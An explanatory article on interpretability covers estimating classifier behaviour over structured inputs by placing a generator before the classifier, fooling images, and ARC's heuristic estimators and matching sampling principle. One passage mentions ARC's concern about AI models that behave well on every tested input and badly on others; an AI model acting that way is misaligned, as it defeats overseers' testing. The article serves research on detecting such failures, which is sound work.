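# Explaining neural network behaviour on structured rather than random inputs

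## Why the choice of inputs changes what there is to explain

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a label, usually with a probability for every possible label. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training algorithm then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it labels a large set of examples correctly. Because nobody writes the finished function by hand, nobody starts out knowing why it gives the answers it does. The field of interpretability tries to explain those answers.

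Anyone who explains a network's behaviour has to decide which inputs the explanation covers. People run classifiers on photographs, sentences and sensor readings, which have regularities. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, for example, and a verb tends to agree with its subject. A structured input is drawn from a distribution with regularities like these, as opposed to independent random bits or Gaussian noise (numbers drawn independently from a bell curve). The most exact accounts of network behaviour concern random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), for example, presents algorithms that use a network's weights to estimate its average output more efficiently than running it on random samples, but both the weights and the inputs are random.

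### Behaviour as an average

Let f be the classifier and D the probability distribution over the inputs on which someone wants to explain f. A behaviour is then an average, E[f(x)] for x drawn from D. Most quantities people quote about classifiers fit this form once f includes a yes-or-no check on the output. If the check gives 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the accuracy. Swapping the 1 and the 0 gives the error rate, and a check for the label "cat" gives the share of inputs labelled "cat".

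The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, uses the same form in *Competing with sampling*. Here the check is a second program that returns 1 when an AI model's output would be catastrophic, so the average is the probability of a catastrophe on D.

The usual way to estimate such an average is to sample N inputs at random from D, run the network on each, and average the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of f(x) divided by N. A check that returns only 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so 10,000 samples give a typical error of half a percentage point or less, and halving that error takes four times as many samples. Sampling is hard to beat because this formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of pixels.

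Sampling still has two weaknesses. First, an event with a probability of 10^-18 takes roughly 10^18 draws to observe even once. Second, sampling gives us a number without an explanation. If a network labels a thousand photographs correctly, something in the weights and in the photographs presumably accounts for it, but we can't tell what from the results alone.

### Almost every possible image is static

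MNIST is a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. If we simplify by making each pixel either black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Uniform noise makes all of them equally likely, which is the same as tossing a fair coin for each pixel, and the result nearly always looks like television static.

Random images very rarely contain a handwritten digit. If a coin toss decides whether to ink each of an image's 784 pixels, about 392 are inked, with a standard deviation of 14. A handwritten digit leaves most of the frame empty. If it inks at most a quarter of the pixels, or 196, a standard bound on coin tosses puts the probability of a random image that sparse below 10^-42, and nearly all such images are scattered specks with no digit in them.

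Suppose two classifiers agree on every image with more than 196 inked pixels and disagree on all the rest. One might classify every handwritten digit correctly and the other might classify every one incorrectly. Yet over uniform noise, the rates at which they output "three" differ by less than 10^-42. We could therefore explain the average over noise completely and exactly and still learn almost nothing about how either network classifies digits.

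### Two bits are enough

Digits differ from static because their pixels depend on one another. A function of two bits is enough to show how such dependence affects an average. One example is f(x1, x2) = x1 AND x2, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If each bit equals 1 half of the time, the two bits can still be either independent or dependent.

| x1 | x2 | Output | Probability if the bits are independent | Probability if the bits are always equal |
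|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The average output is 1/4 when the bits are independent and 1/2 when they are equal. The function and the average of each bit are the same in both columns, and only the dependence between the bits differs. In general E[x1 x2] = E[x1]E[x2] + Cov(x1, x2), where the covariance Cov(x1, x2) measures how much the two bits vary together. It is 0 for independent bits and 1/4 for equal ones. If the bits were always opposite, it would be -1/4 and the output would never be 1. The AND gate alone is therefore an incomplete explanation of why the function outputs 1 half of the time for equal bits, since half of that average comes from the covariance, which is a property of D.

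The choice of inputs matters much more for rarer events. ARC considers an output that counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-18, which can be estimated with about three million draws by measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. Whether they are independent depends on the network and D together, and cannot be determined from the three separate rates.

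Dependence can also arise inside a network whose inputs are pure noise. ARC's example is the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3) with three independent fair bits. Its output is 1 only when all three bits are 1, which happens 1/8 of the time. Treating the two bracketed parts as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, which is wrong because both parts depend on x2. A classifier running on photographs has dependence from both its inputs and its own structure.

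### What networks do far from natural data

Two older results made it widely known that we can infer little about a network's behaviour on the rest of the input space from its good performance on natural images. The first is from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which evolved images by altering them at random and keeping, for each class, the image that the network labelled with the highest confidence (the probability it assigns to a label). For a network trained on MNIST, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, on images that no person would take for digits.

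The larger network was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Evolving each pixel separately mostly failed on it, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. Evolving small formulas that draw regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%. Nguyen and colleagues called the resulting pictures "fooling images". Their leading hypothesis was that a classifier only learns to divide the space of inputs among the classes, so each class gets a region far larger than the part its training examples occupy. A model that also represented how probable an image is could lower its confidence on improbable images.

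The later result is a theorem from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). It concerns networks built from the ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is a linear function plus a constant on each. For almost any input x, as the number α grows, αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, the score of every class changes at a constant rate, and one class's lead over the others keeps growing. The last step of the network turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so that class's probability tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical linear parts, and in a trained network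 they hardly ever would.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values have a maximum. But they found that multiplying noise by a median factor of 1.5 was enough to push their MNIST network to 99.9% confidence. After they clipped the results back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of them.

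Fooling images come from a search, and the theorem concerns a path that runs outwards without end, so neither result describes an average over noise, though people often cite them as if they did. Hein and colleagues report averages in the same paper, and these vary a great deal with D. With the same weights throughout, their MNIST network had a mean top confidence of 0.991 on digits, 0.821 on images of handwritten letters and 0.463 on noise. Half of the noise images were made by shuffling the pixels of real digits, and all of them were then smoothed. When they searched near each noise image for the most confident variant, the mean rose to 1.000. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was much more confident on noise than the MNIST network, with a mean of 0.825 against 0.949 on its own test images.

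Later work has partly changed this picture. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied realistic departures from the training data across eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches and product reviews. As the inputs grew less familiar, predictions tended to move towards a constant, roughly the guess that does best when the input is ignored. They trace this to the inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals and the network's built-in constants come to dominate the output. Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately optimised to mislead the network, were an exception.

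Search can still find images that fool networks. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a black image and changed one random colour value at a time, keeping a change only if it raised the network's confidence in a chosen class. Median confidence reached 96.85% on AlexNet, 98.02% on ResNet-50 (also convolutional, but newer) and 99.61% on ViT-B/16, a transformer, with less than 4% of the pixels altered. Retraining the networks on fooling images did not stop the search when it was allowed more attempts. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) extended the method to OpenCLIP and DINOv3, which turn images into lists of numbers so that they can be searched and compared. After edits to about 0.3% of a white canvas, OpenCLIP ranked the intended label first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. Random specks added without the search did not have this effect.

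Some methods repair the behaviour that the theorem describes. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) gives a method with provably low confidence far from the training data, which an ordinary ReLU network does not guarantee. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) achieves a similar guarantee by pairing the classifier with a second network that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

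### Three things people mean by "explanation"

Researchers use the word "explanation" for at least three different things. The first is a picture or sentence for a person, such as a heat map over a photograph or the remark that a certain unit responds to curves. The second is a proof that the network's accuracy on D is at least some figure. The third is a formal account that an algorithm takes as input and uses to estimate the average over D, whether or not any person could follow it. ARC calls this third kind a heuristic explanation.

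All three are easy to give for the AND gate with equal bits. The sentence is "the inputs are copies of each other, so the output is the first bit". The proof lists the two inputs that can occur and averages the outputs. The heuristic explanation supplies the covariance of the two bits, 1/4, to an algorithm that would otherwise multiply their averages and return 1/4.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on an algorithmic task and wrote several proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checked every input and gave the tightest bound. Shorter proofs used more of the network's structure, but their bounds were looser. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* takes this as a sign of what would go wrong at scale. A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of every interaction between parts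 of the network, including interactions that have no real bearing on the behaviour. And it is very hard to prove that structure is absent. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it.

A heuristic explanation allows the kind of reasoning behind that expectation. By default it treats quantities as unrelated, then corrects the estimate for any structure someone has pointed out. The estimate can therefore be wrong. For example, an algorithm that lacks the information that the bits are equal returns 1/4 and has to revise it later. On the small transformer, ARC's heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, but it came with no guarantee. ARC also expects that such an explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network, which would make it unsuitable for people who want to understand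 the network themselves.

The following sections cover all three kinds of explanation, with the most detail on heuristic explanations. Both proofs and heuristic explanations need a usable mathematical description of the input distribution D. Fair random bits can be described in one line, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. ARC suggests representing it with a generative model that turns noise into photographs.

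## Putting a generative model in front of the classifier

A generative model, or generator, is a program that produces new examples similar to its training examples. For instance, an image generator trained on photographs of animals turns a list of random numbers into a new picture of an animal. Different numbers give a different picture.

A generator can therefore take the place of a formula for D. Write g for the generator and z for the random numbers, or noise. Running a classifier f on a generated input takes three steps:

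1. Draw z from a simple distribution, such as independent Gaussian numbers.
2. Compute the input x = g(z).
3. Compute the classifier's output f(x).

The last two steps are both ordinary calculations, so together they form one larger network, f(g(z)). The input of this composed network is noise. If D_g is the distribution of the pictures that g produces, then

E[f(x)] over x drawn from D_g = E[f(g(z))] over the noise z.

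This is exact, because drawing a picture from D_g means drawing z and running g on it. An average over structured inputs is therefore an average over noise.

The formal statements in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) concern a network whose input is a string of fair random bits. A footnote explains how they could also apply to a network that people run on structured inputs, such as a classifier for pictures of animals. ARC proposes putting a generator that turns random noise into animal pictures in front of the classifier and studying the two as one network. Other researchers use generators to search for a classifier's failures or to make pictures that explain it to people, but here the generator only has to define the input distribution.

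### Where the dependence goes

The AND gate with two equal bits shows the effect of composing a network with a generator. The generator g(z) = (z, z) produces these inputs by copying one fair bit. The composed network computes z AND z, which equals z, so its average is 1/2.

The covariance was previously a separate fact about D, but in the composed network it follows from the wiring, because both inputs of the gate come from the same bit. ARC's three-bit circuit has the same kind of dependence, since one bit feeds two gates. An estimator that multiplies averages would still return 1/4, but the network now contains all the information needed to correct that estimate.

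Image generators do the same on a larger scale. One number in z might affect the brightness of every pixel in the sky, so those pixels vary together. An explanation of the composed network can trace their covariance back to that number.

### What can serve as the generator

Several families of generator fit this construction. They differ in the kind of noise they use and in how much computation they add before the classifier.

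A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks that are trained together. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. To generate a new image, we drop the encoder and feed Gaussian noise to the decoder. The decoder's output is the centre of a distribution over images, so a true sample also needs a little independent noise added to each pixel. Many people leave out this pixel noise. Either way, the result is a valid g, but the input distributions differ slightly.

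The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns a short list of random numbers into an image in one pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, while the generator's weights change to make this harder. Only the generator is needed after training.

A normalising flow is a chain of invertible layers, so z must contain as many numbers as the image. Invertibility also makes it possible to compute the exact probability density of any image x = g(z), which is the density of z divided by the factor by which g stretches volume at z. The review *Generative Modeling* (2025) notes that GANs, by contrast, provide only samples.

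Diffusion models learn to remove noise from corrupted images. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and apply the same denoising network repeatedly. Some versions add fresh noise after each step, and these extra random numbers are also part of z. Others are deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Many recent models work on a compressed version of the image and use a VAE decoder to turn the result into pixels.

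Repeated denoising makes the composed network very deep. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) ran standard diffusion models for 50 steps and specially shortened ones for four. If the denoising network had 30 layers, 50 steps would put 1,500 layers in front of the classifier, all reusing the same 30 sets of weights. This reuse may itself be a difficulty, since ARC expects random recurrent networks, which also apply the same weights repeatedly, to be much harder for its methods than networks with separate weights in each layer.

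Autoregressive text models need one more step, because the software that runs them usually makes the random choices internally. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. These choices can be made explicit by drawing a uniformly random number u between 0 and 1 for each position in the text, laying the tokens' probabilities end to end along that interval, and taking the token whose stretch contains u. If "cat" has probability 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and "horse" 0.1, then u = 0.72 gives "dog". The full set of numbers determines the text, so the model can be treated as an ordinary function of noise.

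| Generator | Noise z | Network passes for one input | Differentiable in z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | A short list of Gaussian numbers, optionally with noise for each pixel | One | Yes |
| GAN | A short list of random numbers, usually Gaussian | One | Yes |
| Normalising flow | As many Gaussian numbers as the image has values | One, through a chain of invertible layers | Yes |
| Diffusion model | As many Gaussian numbers as the image or its compressed version has values, sometimes with more at each step | One or more per step | Yes, but the derivative runs back through every step |
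| Autoregressive text model | One uniform number per token | One per token | No |

The last column matters for any method that differentiates the output with respect to the noise, for example to find which changes in z would change the label. This works for the image generators, except at kinks such as a ReLU's at zero. It fails for text at the choice of token. Moving u from 0.72 to 0.73 changes nothing, while moving it past 0.9 replaces "dog" with "horse" and may alter every later word. The derivative with respect to u is therefore zero almost everywhere, although the average over u is still well defined and sampling can still estimate it.

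### Class labels

Measuring a classifier's error rate requires a correct label for each input, and an image generated from noise alone doesn't have one. A conditional generator solves this by taking a label y along with the noise z and producing an image of that class, g(z, y). Text-to-image models do the same with a written prompt, such as the name of the class.

One first draws y with the frequency that each class has in D, then draws z, and finally checks whether the classifier's label for g(z, y) is y. With h(x) for the label that the classifier gives to x, the accuracy is

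accuracy = E[1 if h(g(z, y)) = y, and 0 otherwise], averaged over both y and z.

The random label y is another noise input, and the comparison is a small addition to the end of the network. Fixing y instead of drawing it gives the accuracy on a single class.

This assumes that the generated picture shows what its label says. If 3% of the pictures don't, a perfect classifier gets a measured accuracy of only 97%. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) tests whether diffusion models produce the right number of objects. The requested numbers went up to ten, but the models so often drew more than ten spheres that the researchers extended their counting classifier to 20 classes. In the composed network, a classifier that correctly counts twelve spheres in a picture labelled "ten" would be marked wrong.

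The quality of a generator can also vary between classes, as *Beyond Real Data* (2025) reports for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. A generator can therefore match the data well overall but poorly for the class of interest.

### How far an imperfect generator can mislead

The composed network gives the average over D_g, but we want the average over D. Two distances between distributions bound the difference between these averages, and the bounds follow directly from the distances' definitions. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) uses both distances to study classifiers trained on generated data.

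The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D_g give to any one set of inputs. If f always lies between 0 and 1, then

|E[f(x)] over D − E[f(x)] over D_g| ≤ TV(D, D_g).

If a check f returns only 0 or 1, its average is the probability of the inputs on which it returns 1, so its averages under D and D_g differ by at most TV. For other functions, the probability that f(x) > t, for any threshold t between 0 and 1, also differs by at most TV between D and D_g. Averaging that probability over all thresholds gives E[f(x)], so the same limit applies to the average. When the check involves labels, TV has to be measured between distributions of image-label pairs.

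If the total variation distance is 0.02 and the classifier's error rate on generated images is 5%, its true error rate is between 3% and 7%, which is precise enough for many purposes. But suppose a rare failure occurs on one in a million generated images. Its true rate could be anything from zero to slightly over 2%, which is about 20,000 times the measured rate. To guarantee that the true rate is at most twice the measured rate, the distance would have to be at most one in a million.

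The Wasserstein-1 distance, W1, takes into account how similar the inputs are. Imagine pairing the inputs from D with inputs from D_g so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. That smallest average is W1. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. For such a function, the two outputs in a pair differ by at most L times the distance within the pair, and averaging over all pairs gives

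|E[f(x)] over D − E[f(x)] over D_g| ≤ L × W1(D, D_g).

If W1 is 0.02 and L is 1, the averages differ by at most 0.02. If L is 50, the limit is 1, which any two average probabilities already satisfy. The limit doesn't apply directly to an error rate, because a check for the correct label jumps between 0 and 1 at the boundary between classes, so it has no finite L. The limit works better for the probability that the classifier assigns to a class.

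The two distances can differ greatly. Digital photographs store each pixel as one of 256 levels. Shifting every pixel in a set of photographs by a thousandth of a level makes a difference no person could see. W1 between the original and shifted sets is tiny, but the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because none of the shifted images is a possible digital photograph. Rounding the pixels removes this gap, but it doesn't remove differences in fine texture, which can have the same effect.

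Nobody can calculate the total variation (TV) distance between real photographs and the output of a generator, but it can be shown to be large by training a detector to tell real from generated images in an equal mix of the two. The best possible detector is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so at a distance of 0.02 no detector could be right more than 51% of the time, while one that was right 99% of the time would prove a distance of at least 0.98. The test can't show that the distance is small, because failing to find a good detector doesn't prove that none exists.

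Odunlami and colleagues ran this test on recent image generators. They took 10,400 photographs from eight ImageNet classes, four of big cats and four of bears, had a vision-language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. Although many of the generated images look like photographs, a detector separated them from the real ones almost perfectly. The total variation distance must therefore be close to 1, which makes the first of the two limits almost uninformative.

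They also showed that the worst case can occur by training a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones, so someone who studied only the composed network would have concluded that the classifier was excellent.

Such a classifier would have to be trained deliberately, and ordinary ones behaved much better. In the same study, 90 networks of different designs were trained only on generated images, and their error rates on generated and real images were strongly correlated, with an r² of up to 0.92. Odunlami and colleagues attribute this to the tendencies of neural networks themselves, since the data alone can't account for it. The correlation is encouraging for composition, but one error rate could still be much higher than the other.

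### What generators leave out

The biggest problem with this method is the pictures that the generator never produces. Suppose 1% of the photographs in D are taken at night, and the classifier gets all of those wrong and 4% of the rest. Its true error rate is 4.96%. If the generator copies the daytime photographs perfectly but never makes a night one, the composed network has an error rate of 4%. Drawing more noise samples doesn't fix this, and even a complete explanation of f(g(z)) would leave out the classifier's failure on night photographs.

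Researchers call a missing or thinly covered part of the data a dropped mode, though usage varies. *CADMA* (2026) measures coverage by pairing real and generated images. It converts each image to features with a pretrained network. Each real image has a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest real neighbour, or less far where images are sparse. A generated image can be paired with a real one if it lies in that neighbourhood, and no image can be paired more than once. The coverage score is the share of real images that are paired.

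With 25,000 real and 25,000 generated ImageNet pictures, the scores of 11 generators ranged from 0.410 to 0.826. Diffusion models averaged 0.708 and GANs 0.527. VAR, a newer model that builds images out of tokens, reached 0.849 in its best setting. On faces, the highest of nine scores was 0.606. Small neighbourhoods lower the score even when the two sets of images match, so a score of 0.826 doesn't mean that 17% of photographs are missing from the generator's output.

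Guidance, which pushes a diffusion model's pictures closer to the requested class, can improve how they look, but its effect on coverage is mixed. In *CADMA*'s results for the diffusion model DiT-XL-2, stronger guidance raised the coverage score from 0.786 to 0.826. But surplus pictures crowded around the same real images also rose from 4.2% to 14.5%, and the share of real images with no generated picture in their neighbourhood rose from 12.7% to 13.9%. Because guidance changes D_g, the generator's definition has to include it.

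The same work gives examples for StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. In a sample of 25,000 images, red cars were too common, ostrich-like birds were too rare, and old-style aircraft and roosters were missing.

How much is missing depends on the measure. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports best scores of about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on faces, 0.7 on bedrooms and 1.0 on ImageNet, and suggests that the differences reflect the size of the training sets. *CADMA* used the same published collection of generated images and found coverage far from complete on ImageNet. Treating any one of these scores as the probability that a real photograph falls outside D_g would be unwise.

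### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

A more practical test is to train a classifier only on generated images and see how well it classifies real photographs. If D_g were the same as D, this classifier should do as well as one trained on real photographs.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 to generate training images for a classifier. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes from the class name, then trained a ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on that model's images.

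| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer models generally did worse, although their images look better and follow prompts more closely. Their pictures tend to show one clearly visible object in the middle of the frame, against a plain or blurred background. This makes the classes easy to tell apart and leaves out much of the variety in real photographs.

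The reverse test is closer to the intended use of a composed network, since the classifier is usually trained on real data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs did comparatively well on the generated images, and better on those from newer generators. The composed network would therefore probably make a classifier look more accurate than it is.

Detailed prompts helped a great deal. Coverage and accuracy both rose when the generators worked from a language model's description of each real photograph. But the description is then another input to g, and the distribution of descriptions has no formula either. One would need either a fixed list of real descriptions or a second generator to write them.

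Better prompts also don't restore fine texture. Part of the loss comes from the VAE that compresses images in many diffusion models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues encoded and decoded real photographs with the VAE of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained a classifier on the results. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but the accuracy of classifiers restricted to fine detail fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

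These generators were trained on huge collections of images, so their outputs would not necessarily match ImageNet. A generator trained on the data it needs to match can do much better. In *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025), classifiers trained only on images from CIFAR-10 diffusion models reached 89.2% to 91.6% accuracy on real test images, compared with 92.5% for training on real images. A generator trained on examples from D is therefore a better choice for a composed network than a general text-to-image model.

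Even a gap of only one percentage point is weak evidence about how the classifier handles unusual images, though. Leaving out every rooster would hardly change the average accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it would hide any failure that occurs only on roosters.

### The generator's own weights

Composition also adds a second trained network, the generator, to the one being explained, and the generator can easily be the larger of the two. Flux-dev has 12 billion weights and ResNet-50 about 25 million, so if they were joined, the generator would have more than 99% of the combined weights.

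ARC asks for an explanation whose length is at most roughly the number of weights, and for an estimator that takes no longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy. When a generator is placed in front of the classifier, both limits apply to the composed network, so a larger generator allows a longer explanation and more computing time. Critics object that adding a generator only moves the problem into the generator, and these limits partly allow for that.

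Existing estimators also don't cover this case yet. The one in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* has good guarantees only for networks at initialisation, when their weights are random. A composed network has suitably random inputs, but both of its parts have trained weights. The paper suggests treating such weights as the sum of a random component and a structured one, which is selected because it makes the network perform well. An estimator would then need a description of the structured component.

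## Formal explanations and the standard of matching sampling

ARC would supply that description as a heuristic explanation, π, which the estimator takes as input along with the network's weights. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding such explanations as a fairly modest goal for interpretability, because finding any explanation should be easier than finding one that people can understand.

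Nobody has defined a formal language in which to write π for networks in general. Most work so far concerns what an estimator should do with π and how accurate its estimates should be.

### Estimates from arguments that are not proofs

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) takes the idea from the way number theorists estimate quantities they can't calculate. One example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number x up to N is prime with a probability of roughly 1/ln N. If we know of no relation between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", we can multiply the two probabilities, which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs. The presumption of independence means multiplying by default in this way. The other steps in such an argument are ordinary deduction.

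Further arguments can change the default estimate. The same calculation predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by 1 as pairs that differ by 2, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only primes that differ by 1. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

The default can also fail badly. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of completed Sudoku grids, in which every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. There are (9!)⁹ ways to fill the nine boxes correctly. Treating the 18 row and column conditions as independent gives an estimate of about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10^21. Most of the gap arises because six of the 18 conditions follow from the others. Three boxes side by side contain each digit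 three times, so if two of the rows running through them are correct, the third must be too. The same is true of columns. Without the six redundant conditions, the estimate rises to about 3 × 10^19. A heuristic explanation is meant to supply facts like these dependencies.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu model their estimator on a proof verifier, a program that reads a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects it. A heuristic estimator reads a quantity and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have:

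- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so a proof that a quantity is at least 0 keeps the estimate at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It multiplies its estimates of two quantities if no argument relates them.

They knew of no estimator with all six. A simple candidate takes the midpoint of whatever range anyone has proved, but its estimates don't add up correctly. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is then 1/2 for each of AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). These estimates add up to 2, although the four quantities always add up to 1.

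Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse, so the list does not require every new argument to improve it. Twin primes are one example. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. That fact alone doubles the estimate, but all the corrections together raise it by only 30%.

A follow-up paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), writes the estimate of Y given arguments π as G(Y | π) and adds the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the paper's example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5 and the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring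 it to the correct answer, 78. Before reading any proof, the best guess at the revised estimate should still be 90, because an estimator that could predict an increase should already have included it. This principle turned out to be hard to satisfy. For one test problem, estimating the average product of jointly Gaussian variables, the paper proves that computing a linear estimator with suitably unpredictable errors is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

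### What "mechanistic" means

This kind of reasoning was called "heuristic" in 2022 and "deductive" in Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). ARC now prefers "mechanistic" because it conveys the goal slightly better, but has no formal definition of the word. Loosely, mechanistic estimation means deducing the average from the network's structure instead of inferring it from examples by sampling.

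ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of its researchers, offers a working rule that the estimator must never assume unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole. For example, if two units vary together on 100 inputs, the estimator must not assume that they do so on other inputs.

Suppose a network takes n bits and returns 0 or 1, and π contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 different inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2^n, because 100 of the 2^n possible inputs contribute 1 each and the rest keep their default of 0. For black-and-white images with 784 pixels, that is about 10^-234. Wu works through the same case with a default of 1/2, and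 the estimate rises only to 1/2 + 50/2^n.

If the network does return 1 on every input, both of these answers are badly wrong and sampling is right. ARC accepts that a mechanistic estimator can be much worse than sampling when π leaves something out. It expects that a short explanation of the constant output exists, and that an estimator given this explanation would return 1. ARC is this strict because it is most worried about AI models that behave well on every input anyone tests and badly on others.

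The rule allows randomness but forbids assuming that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Wu points out that replacing the random numbers in a sampling program with a fixed pseudorandom sequence would make the program deterministic, but it would still rely on this assumption. ARC allows an estimator to pick inputs at random as long as it doesn't generalise from them. In ARC's example, each number up to 2^30 has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average value. After checking m numbers, a sampling estimator divides the sum of their values by m, while the mechanistic estimator divides the same sum by 2^30.

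Some cases are still borderline. One of Wu's estimators has to solve many two-variable problems, and he sees no harm in solving them by sampling, because a few samples can cover such a small space. ARC's rule, read literally, has no exception for small problems.

### Two cases where structure helps

In ARC's example of the three one-in-a-million conditions, π would be the statement that a catastrophe requires all three and that they are independent. Multiplying the three rates then gives 10^-18. ARC's figure of about three million samples allows a million for each condition, enough to find only one occurrence on average. The chance of seeing every condition at least once is about 25%, and otherwise the estimated product is 0. With 100 million samples for each condition, each estimated rate would typically be within 10% of the truth and the product within about 17%. Sampling catastrophes directly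 would take about 3 × 10^19 draws to reach the same accuracy, a hundred billion times as many.

This method still samples each condition, so it isn't fully mechanistic by ARC's rule. ARC adds that an estimator could do even better if π also described the structure of each condition.

The estimator needs no sampling for the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). Multiplying averages gives 1/16, as before, but if π includes the fact that both brackets use x2, the estimator can treat the two values of x2 separately. When x2 is 0, the output is 0. When x2 is 1, the brackets reduce to x1 and x3, which are independent, so the output averages 1/4. Each case has probability 1/2, so the correct average is 1/8.

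The error grows as a bit is reused more often. If ten brackets each combine x2 with a different bit, multiplying their averages gives an estimate of about one in a million, but the output is 1 whenever all eleven bits are 1, which happens one time in 2,048.

### The matching sampling principle

Until 2025, ARC had no benchmark for deciding when an estimator was good enough. It now uses sampling as the benchmark, in a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Write θ for a network's weights and f_θ for the function it computes on a string x of fair random bits. In its first version, the principle claims that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every choice of weights θ there is an explanation π no longer than a constant times the number of weights, such that for every tolerance ε > 0, G(θ, π, ε) meets three conditions:

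1. Time: it takes at most a constant times as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Error: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[f_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[f_θ(x)].
3. It is mechanistic.

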